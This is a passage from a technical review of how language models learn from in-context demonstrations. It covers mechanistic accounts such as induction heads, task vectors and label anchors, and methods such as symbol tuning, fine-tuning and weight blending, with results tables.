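The fourth step could affect the result of a stripped test. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. A closed lookup might also explain why Flan-PaLM did worse than guessing with one demonstration per class, although nobody has looked for this mechanism in that model.

When no label repeated, Qwen3-4B wrote a label for only 10% of prompts, compared with 67% for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen's margin still slightly favoured the right label, by 0.24 nats. Label-probability scoring would detect this preference, while generation scoring would mostly record missing answers.

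A formula describes how a reader divides its attention:

share on matching labels = n × e^L / (n × e^L + (N − n) + S)

Here n of the N labels match the query's class, L is the head's preference for a matching label over a non-matching one, and S stands for everything else, mainly the first token. In an invented example using the film prompt, n = 2, N = 4 and L = 2. If S is 60, the matching labels get 19% of the attention. If the repeat signal cuts S to 4, they get 71%. That is a drop of 2.7 nats, compared with measured drops of 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in the three sharpest readers.

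The source of the signal is less certain. Sixteen early heads detect repeated labels, but removing them lowered Qwen's margin by only 0.28 nats and raised SmolLM3's by 0.90. Gao and Gao think the model needs the signal because most text contains no demonstrations, so copying a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. They tested this by training small transformers from scratch. The signal developed only when, during training, looking up a label that hadn't repeated gave wrong answers.

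### How much of the answer the named heads carry

Patching in the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite answer reproduced 60% of the difference between the two prompts in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3, and about half in Llama.

A stricter test keeps only the named heads working at the last arrow and gives every other head its output from a different prompt of the same kind. With 79 heads kept, Qwen's margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27 nats for labels like foo and bar, and from 1.14 to 0.67 for rare words. Keeping random sets of about the same size left almost no margin. These results depend on what replaces the other heads' outputs. When Gao and Gao replaced them with averages over ordinary text, keeping the named heads preserved none of the margin either.

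When Gao and Gao added 110 heads they had found in prompts with meaningful labels, the margin for foo and bar rose to 1.44 nats, far above the intact model's 0.55. They call this circuit complete for the layers where the lookup happens. It contains enough to produce the answer, but its margin is too large because it omits heads that reduce it. The full model also still processed the rest of the prompt, including the label tokens.

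The evidence comes from short sentences, mostly with two classes and at most twelve demonstrations, and from models of up to 8 billion parameters. The attention formula fails at eighteen demonstrations, because a head gives nearly the same total attention to nine matching labels as to six. None of the prompts had an instruction. Davidson and colleagues found that models process instructions and demonstrations with largely different components, so the same heads may matter much less when a prompt includes both.

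### Meaningful and flipped labels

Gao and Gao also ran each prompt with meaningful labels, once in their usual sense and once flipped. The right answer was always the one that followed the demonstrations. Two simple averages then split the margin:

part that follows the demonstrations = (usual + flipped) / 2

part that follows the words' meaning = (usual − flipped) / 2

These are the results in nats for four sizes of Qwen3 base models.

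| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Follows the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Follows the meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model the two parts cancel out, so it favors neither label when the labels are flipped. In the largest, the demonstrations outweigh the other part by about 1 nat, or odds of nearly 3 to 1. The 2023 tests also found that only large models followed flipped labels, but here the change appears gradually within one model family. Readers, suppressing heads and a working repeat signal were all present at 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models seem to have stronger versions of them. This is further evidence against a fixed size threshold.

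The influence of word meaning lies mostly outside the lookup. Gao and Gao found heads that suppress this influence, and their combined effect grew from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. They link this growth to the improvement on flipped labels. The evidence for the link is weak because they tested only four model sizes, and the readers' combined effect also grew with each increase in size. They also screened 640 heads in the two larger models and 288 in the two smaller ones, which could account for some of the increase.

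The result from the 8-billion-parameter model is evidence against Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size can't learn flipped labels, but the conditions were easier. The prompts had twelve demonstrations instead of eight, no instruction contradicted the demonstrations, and the classes were as distinct as English and Spanish.

Instruction tuning multiplied both parts of the 4-billion-parameter model's margin by about two and a half, to 7.30 nats for the part that follows the demonstrations and 6.75 for the part that follows the labels' meaning. Their ratio hardly changed, so tuning didn't make label meanings dominate in this model as it had in Flan-PaLM. The heads that Gao and Gao had found in the base model still carried 79% of the part that follows the demonstrations.

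### Induction heads

Gao and Gao built on several older explanations, each of which accounts for part of the behaviour. One of them involves induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and A appears again, the head finds the first A and copies the B that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads are a general source of in-context learning. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

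The evidence that models rely on induction heads is strong for sequences of arbitrary tokens. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters still performed above chance without its induction heads, so it must have had another way to do the task.

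In the film prompt, an induction head at the last arrow would find the earlier arrows and the labels after them. That explains why the model answers "foo" or "bar", but not why it gives one rather than the other. A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues found a similar division, with one group of attention heads favouring the label words in general and another favouring the right label over the others. The first group overlapped heavily with induction heads. Removing its top heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top heads of the second group left most answers valid but lowered accuracy by about 30%.

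When the labels were 0 and 1, removing the first group of heads had little effect. Those heads seem to be tied to particular label names, so a mechanism found with "positive" and "negative" may not be the one that handles arbitrary labels. Gao and Gao's readers could choose the label in that case, since they work like induction heads but match a class instead of an exact token.

### Task vectors

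Task vectors are the best explanation of how demonstrations identify a task the model already knows. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested seven models on 18 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt gave demonstrations, then an input and an arrow for the model to complete. The researchers used a middle layer's activation at that last arrow as the task vector and patched it into a run that contained only a new input and an arrow. The two inputs differed so that the vector would not contain the new answer. The models kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the demonstrations in the prompt.

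The vector could also override demonstrations in the prompt. When the demonstrations gave the next letter of the alphabet as the answer and the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. The models had already learned tasks like these in pretraining, so the experiment is good evidence of task recognition but provides little evidence about whether one vector can encode a new pairing such as "foo" for praise.

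Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a small number of attention heads. The vector often included information about the possible outputs, but couldn't be rebuilt from that information alone. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that these heads are distinct from induction heads but correlated with them. How the vector forms is still unsettled, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations.

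### Label words as anchors

The anchor account is the closest to the lookup. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that label words collect information from the demonstrations in early layers and that later layers retrieve it from those words. When they stopped label words from attending to earlier text in the first five layers, the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J changed substantially. Blocking attention in the last five layers, or for other words, had little effect.

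The two models were near chance with arbitrary labels, so Wang and colleagues used LLaMA-33B to test the labels A and B. It reached 83.0% on film phrases and showed the same pattern. These results explain why the label tokens matter so much, but not what they store. Gao and Gao found that class information arrives in the middle layers, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' findings about depth. The difference may arise because blocking all earlier text removes more than the class of a sentence. Liu also notes that the anchor account predicts that a model will favour demonstrated labels, but doesn't predict that later layers will overwrite a correct answer.

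### The Bayesian account

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes and leaves open which heads do it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the long-range coherence of pretraining documents. To predict such a document well, a model has to infer the hidden concept behind it, and it can use the same ability to infer the task that a set of demonstrations share:

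P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, query) × P(task | prompt)

This explains why random labels often do little harm, since they still reveal the task. Small models that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text were also sensitive to the order of demonstrations, and sometimes did better without any demonstrations.

Arbitrary labels are harder to explain this way, because a task missing from pretraining would have a prior probability of zero, which no number of demonstrations can raise. The account can still work if the model has learned a more general task, such as "each label stands for a familiar class". Gao and Gao's lookup may be how a model carries out that general task. The model's inference isn't exactly Bayesian, however. Reordering twelve demonstrations moved the margin by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts, whereas order wouldn't affect a learner that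 treats demonstrations as independent evidence.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the account with steering, which adds a fixed direction to the language model's activations. They predicted that steering would change the prior odds of a behaviour and demonstrations would add evidence, so the two effects would add up in log odds. Across five persona tasks, their fitted model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's behaviour on held-out data. This strongly supports the account as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the language model stores probabilities for tasks.

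Task recognition and task learning can also develop as separate mechanisms in the same architecture. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, in which each symbol depended only on the one before. When the set was small, the network learned to identify which process had produced a sequence, using an internal task vector, and failed on new processes. When the set was large, it developed an induction head that estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, so it also worked on new processes. For sets of intermediate size, the network first learned the general method and later switched to relying on memorised processes.

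## Making a model better at learning from demonstrations alone

The easiest way to help a model with a stripped prompt is to restore the missing information. The remedies below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Remedy | What it takes | When it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| State the task or explain the labels | A few sentences | Nobody can state the rule |
| Add demonstrations | More labelled examples, longer prompts | Labels are scarce or the prompt is full |
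| Correct the label scores | Label probabilities, sometimes a second run | The provider hides probabilities, or answers are free text |
| Blend base and instruction-tuned weights | Both sets of weights | The developer has not released them |
| Fine-tune on the task | Tens of labelled examples, access to training | Tasks change too often to train for each |
| Symbol-tune the model | Many datasets and much more computing | Few users can train a large model |

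A test of learning from demonstrations rules out the first remedy, since it restores the very cues that the test removes.

### Remedies without training

Wei and colleagues found that restoring the label names to fully stripped prompts raised Flan-PaLM's average accuracy by 17 to 20 points at every model size. Restoring the instruction instead raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points for the three larger models and didn't help the 8B model. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by only 5.5 to 11.1 points on the same prompts. A company with in-house ticket codes should therefore start by writing down what each code means.

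Sometimes a model has only examples to learn from because nobody can explain the task. An experienced clerk may sort tickets consistently without being able to say how, or the person who invented the codes may have left.

An explanation can also help when labels contradict their usual meaning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* trained Gemma-2 on a navigation puzzle with "yes" and "no" swapped. Warning the model during both training and testing that all answers were flipped raised accuracy substantially, whether or not its training prompts included demonstrations.

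Adding more demonstrations is the next thing to try, since just two per class made many of the minimal prompts in Pecher and colleagues' tests much more stable. But *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that four small base models improved, peaked and then got worse as demonstrations were added, and that even larger models got sharply worse beyond 900. Three demonstrations matched tuning on 5,000 examples, but tuning kept improving with more data. A tester should therefore plot accuracy against the number of demonstrations before filling the prompt.

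Worked solutions are riskier than plain labelled examples. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), one worked solution lowered reasoning models' accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. These models could already attempt the problems without examples, so the result is weak evidence about how models learn new labels.

When a model separates the classes but favours one label, calibration can correct the bias with little compute. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) traces such biases to the label names, the prompt and the model's prior knowledge of the task.

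A related method tries to strengthen the effect of the pairs themselves. *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (2025) runs each query twice, once with the right demonstrations and once with wrongly paired ones, and amplifies the difference:

new score = score with right pairs + α × (score with right pairs − score with wrong pairs)

Suppose the right pairs give foo a score of 1.0 and bar 1.2, while the wrong pairs give foo 0.2 and bar 1.4. With α = 1, foo rises to 1.8 and bar falls to 1.0, so the answer changes to foo. The method makes the wrong pairs by replacing the inputs and keeping the labels in place, so any bias from the order or frequency of the labels is the same in both runs and cancels out when the scores are subtracted. If the model ignores the pairs, both runs produce the same scores and the method doesn't change the answer.

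### Fine-tuning on the task itself

Someone who needs a model to do one task well can train it on that task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* compared three ways of using the same labelled examples: as demonstrations, as ordinary training data, and as training prompts that each contain demonstrations. The table gives Gemma-2's average accuracy on 23 difficult tasks, with 30 labelled examples per task.

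| Method | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuning with demonstrations in the prompt | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |

The combined method also did best on Wei and colleagues' eleven test tasks, where the 2B model reached 84.3%, compared with 74.9% from demonstrations alone. One demonstration per training prompt gave most of the benefit.

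The combined method also solved the even-or-odd task on binary digits, which Gemma-2 27B could hardly do from demonstrations alone. It reached 100% with about 30 examples, while ordinary fine-tuning needed about 100 examples. A model that fails to learn a task from a prompt may therefore still be able to learn it through fine-tuning.

How the trainer picks the demonstrations affects what the model learns. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), which covers translation and two kinds of formal-language output, models trained with random demonstrations gained little from demonstrations closely related to the input at test time. Models trained with demonstrations similar to the input tended to copy labels and did worse when no similar demonstrations were available. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations, both within each prompt and across training batches, avoided both problems.

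*ICL Markup* (2023) describes a form of training that takes less compute. It adds a few special tags to the vocabulary to mark where an input or a label begins, and trains only those tags. The same tags then work on new classification tasks without more training.

### Symbol tuning

Symbol tuning aims to improve a model's performance on tasks it has never seen. Wei and colleagues applied it to Flan-PaLM so that the model wouldn't have to relearn how to follow instructions.

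1. Take 22 public classification datasets, including sentiment, entailment, paraphrase and topic tasks, with at most 25,000 examples from each. This gave 291,693 examples.
2. For each prompt, pick a dataset, 2 to 10 demonstrations per class and one of ten plain templates, such as "Input" and "Output" or an arrow. Leave out the instruction.
3. Replace each label name throughout the prompt with a symbol drawn from about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and words.
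4. Train the model to produce the right symbols, for 4,000 steps at 8B and 62B and 1,000 steps at 540B.

A thousand steps took 16 minutes on 64 of Google's TPUv4 chips for the 8B model, 70 minutes on 128 chips for the 62B model and 6 hours on 512 chips for the 540B model. The full runs used about 70, 600 and 3,100 chip-hours, respectively. That is modest for a developer, since the original instruction tuning took at least ten times as many steps.

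These are the average accuracies after symbol tuning, with the change in brackets.

| Flan-PaLM | Both cues | No instruction | No label names | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 57.6 (−6.3) | 54.3 (−7.3) | 58.2 (+15.8) | 52.8 (+8.6) |
| 62B | 75.5 (+1.2) | 70.8 (+0.8) | 71.4 (+14.4) | 60.3 (+9.8) |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 78.9 (+1.6) | 74.5 (+4.2) | 71.8 (+15.5) | 62.1 (+11.1) |
| 540B | 84.4 (+2.2) | 78.8 (+1.4) | 80.0 (+9.3) | 63.6 (+5.5) |

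Symbol tuning produced the largest gains, 9.3 to 15.8 points, when the prompt had an instruction and arbitrary labels. When the prompt had neither an instruction nor meaningful labels, the gains were 5.5 to 11.1 points. This difference is surprising if symbol tuning mainly teaches a model to work out the task, because the instruction already states the task.

A likely reason is that the instruction had been leading the untuned models to answer with the wrong words. This probably happened when one 62B model scored 32% at classifying sentences as subjective or objective. After symbol tuning, it scored 82%, and much of that gain probably came from learning to answer with the symbols in the prompt. Prompts without instructions or label names are also more ambiguous, and training can't recover information that four demonstrations per class don't contain.

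Most of the 540B model's average gain of 5.5 points came from two of the eleven tasks. Accuracy rose from 66% to 94% on recognising legal sentences that overrule an earlier decision, and from 62% to 92% on recognising complaints in tweets. The average gain on the other nine tasks was 0.3 points, and accuracy on one of them, recognising subjective sentences, fell from 77% to 60%. The 62B model's gain was much broader, with improvements on ten of the eleven tasks.

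The 8B model lost 6.3 and 7.3 points when the prompt had label names. When given an instruction, the tuned model did no better with meaningful label names than with arbitrary ones, which suggests that it treated "positive" as just another symbol. Wei and colleagues retrained the model on one type of symbol at a time and found that the loss depends on the type used.

| Symbols used to tune the 8B model | Both cues | No instruction | No label names | Neither | Flipped labels |
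|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symbol tuning | 63.9 | 61.6 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 26.5 |
| Integers | 66.9 | 65.5 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 33.3 |
| Letter combinations | 63.5 | 61.8 | 56.7 | 54.7 | 34.3 |
| Words | 60.6 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| All three | 57.6 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 52.8 | 53.0 |

Training on integer labels kept most of the benefit on stripped prompts and avoided the loss. It helped little with flipped labels, where training on words was far more effective, probably because a model learns to disregard a word's usual meaning only when its training contains words used with the wrong meaning. Someone with a small model and numeric codes as labels could reasonably train on integers alone.

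The larger models kept their general abilities. Their scores with demonstrations on MMLU and a set of hard reasoning tasks changed by no more than about one point.

### Transfer to lists, binary strings and flipped labels

Wei and colleagues also tested the models on tasks without classes. In the list-function tasks, a model sees four pairs of number lists and has to apply the same operation, such as removing the last element, to a new list. In the simple Turing concepts, it has to infer an operation on binary strings, such as swapping zeros and ones. The training data contained neither kind of task. The table shows the gains in points, first over the original model and then over one given the same number of extra steps of ordinary instruction tuning.

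| Flan-PaLM | Lists, against original | Lists, against extra tuning | Turing, against original | Turing, against extra tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 18.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
| 62B | 11.1 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 22.4 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 15.5 | 5.2 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| 540B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 7.0 |

The second comparison is fairer, and under it the gain on lists for the 62B model with longer pretraining shrinks by two thirds. The reported Turing percentages all fit a test of 85 items. If that was the test's size, the 540B model's gain of 4.7 points is four more right answers. The smaller models' results are more convincing and are the best sign in the paper that symbol tuning teaches more than choosing between two labels.

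Symbol tuning raised agreement with flipped demonstrations by 26.5 points for the 8B model, 33.7 for the 62B model and 34.0 for the 540B model, but the averages after tuning were still only 53.0% to 62.3%, where chance is 50%. The 540B model scored 54.7%, compared with about 86% on the same six tasks with correct label names and no instruction. The tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels on a few datasets, including overruling and complaints. On average, they matched or slightly exceeded the base models, so symbol tuning mostly recovered an ability that instruction tuning had weakened.

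### Better learning or practice at the test format?

Training and the tests without instructions used the same ten templates. The test symbols were new but came from the same three categories as the training symbols. A model could therefore improve by adapting to bare lists of examples, or by learning that any repeated word after "Output" is a permitted answer. That would explain why the gap between tuned and untuned models was widest with one demonstration per class, where Flan-PaLM seemed not to treat the symbols as labels.

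The two main controls don't settle this. Extra instruction tuning shows that more training steps alone can't explain the results, but it used ordinary prompts, so the models got no practice with the stripped format. After accounting for the extra tuning, the gains were 6.4 to 13.8 points with an instruction and arbitrary labels, and 4.1 to 9.7 points with arbitrary labels and no instruction. The 4.1-point gain, for the 540B model, is within the margin of error for 704 test items.

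The other control used symbol-tuning prompts in which every demonstration got its own random symbol. Models trained this way did no better on arbitrary labels than untuned ones, and often did worse. The lack of consistent pairing may not be the only reason. With 30,000 symbols to draw from, the right answer almost never appeared earlier in the prompt, so the model couldn't learn to reuse a demonstrated label either. A better control would draw two symbols for each prompt and shuffle them among the demonstrations and the query. That would teach the format and the list of permitted answers while leaving no mapping to learn.

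The most useful control would be a model trained on the same datasets, templates and numbers of demonstrations, also without instructions, but with the original label names. Any advantage of symbol tuning over that model would come from the arbitrary labels. The test should also include templates that neither model saw in training.

Agrawal and Ganapathy (2025), in *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning*, came close to this with a 13-billion-parameter model that takes speech as input. They trained it in one prompt format with three kinds of label: the usual names, symbols such as "alpha", and the usual names with their definitions reshuffled for each training batch. They call the last kind "random labels", but the labels are consistent within a prompt. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, for tasks not used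 in training, averaged over one to five demonstrations.

| Test task | No tuning | Usual names | Symbols | Swapped definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue acts | 19.2 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 43.1 |
| Sentiment | 23.0 | 37.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Named entities | 2.0 | 12.0 | 17.9 | 20.6 |

Training with the usual label names achieved between 63% and 83% of the gain from training with symbols, so most of the improvement came from practice with the format and the kind of task. The symbols helped further on two of the three tasks. The comparison tests Wei and colleagues' method only indirectly, because every prompt included an instruction and definitions of the classes, and each model trained on only one dataset. Wei and colleagues found that symbol tuning on one or two datasets helps with arbitrary labels but hurts when label names are present, and that adding datasets generally improves results.

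Swapping the definitions had by far the largest effect on dialogue acts. When the meaning of "alpha" changes during training, the model has to use each prompt because it can't memorise a fixed class for the label. Tamkin and colleagues' tuning on ambiguous prompts similarly made the answer depend on the demonstrations.

Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made another controlled comparison, using images, in *SymDPO*. They had noticed that one vision-language model did better when the pictures in its demonstrations were blank or missing. They replaced the answers in the demonstrations with unrelated strings, so that "narrow" and "wide" became "rhondda" and "odwyer", and trained models to prefer the string that matched the picture. This raised accuracy on a standard set of visual questions by 0.5 to 2.0 points across three models, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the same kind of preference training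 with ordinary answers. The gains are small, but practice with odd strings can't explain them, because the test prompts had normal answers.

*Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024) applied symbol tuning to a Llama-2 model that had not been instruction-tuned, and found that a mismatch between the training data and the model's later use can greatly affect performance.

The strongest evidence for real learning comes from tables of numbers. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks from about three million randomly generated causal models. Each task was to predict one of up to ten classes from several columns of numbers, with the class numbers shuffled so that their order carried no information. On real datasets from finance, biology and other fields, the trained model's accuracy kept rising from 8 to 1,024 demonstrations.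 With up to 512 demonstrations, it stayed within about 2% of the accuracy of a random forest, a standard statistical classifier. When prompts had many demonstrations, it averaged about 15% higher than the accuracy of models such as GPT-5-mini.

The test prompts stated the output format but left out the column names and task description. Since the model had no familiar category such as sentiment to rely on, it must have learned the mapping from the examples. It still scored 75.4% on MMLU with 50 demonstrations. But the training and test prompts shared a compact table layout, and the method has so far covered only tabular data.

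### Whether ordinary post-training weakens the ability

Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, has changed a lot since Flan-PaLM. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. On tasks where examples have to change what the model predicts, such as how a particular person will answer a survey, the instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general knowledge and ability tests, where examples bring out knowledge or abilities the model already has, it was less accurate in 2 of 24 and more accurate in 8.

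This fits the earlier finding that instruction tuning weakens a model's response to flipped labels but not to arbitrary ones. The researchers tried three prompt formats for each instruction-tuned model and kept the best, so an unsuitable format is probably not the cause of the weaker results. The tuned models do worse partly because they are overconfident. When predicting individual survey answers, the tuned Gemma was nearly as accurate as the base model (40.4% against 42.1%), but its average loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was almost three times as high.

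Their remedy, spectrum tuning, resembles symbol tuning. It trains a model on a task description followed by many examples in random order, and drops the description a fifth of the time. On unseen multiple-choice tasks, accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2. Training started from base models, so the results show how to avoid the loss but not how to repair a model that already has it.

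Vision-language models show a similar trade-off. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested seven of them on image captioning and found that instruction tuning can make a model rely less on its demonstrations.

Users with access to both versions of a model can undo some of the tuning without any training. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, blended the two sets of weights:

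blended weights = base + λ × (instruction-tuned − base)

They tried nine values of λ on 18 open-weight models and 21 ordinary language tasks with demonstrations. The best value was always below 1, and for 17 models the blend beat both originals. The largest improvement over the better original was 2.5 points, for Llama-3 8B. These gains are slightly inflated because the researchers chose λ on the same tasks they report. The blend that was best for demonstrations usually followed instructions less well. Its win rate on open-ended requests fell by 15.8 points for Llama-3 8B, but by only 0.9 points for the newer Llama-3.3 70B.

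The unblended scores don't support a general preference for base models, since the base and instruction-tuned versions each did better on nine of the 18. The base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did better, while the instruction-tuned versions did better for all five models from the Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 releases. Recent post-training seems to do little harm on ordinary tasks, where demonstrations mostly show what to do. These tasks kept their usual labels, so a tester interested in arbitrary or flipped labels should run both versions.

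Wei and colleagues tried symbol tuning only on Flan-PaLM, and no developer seems to have reported using it in a released model. But developers rarely publish everything they train on, so a new model may have been trained on symbol-tuning prompts. Testing with unfamiliar templates is therefore as useful a precaution as testing with unfamiliar labels.
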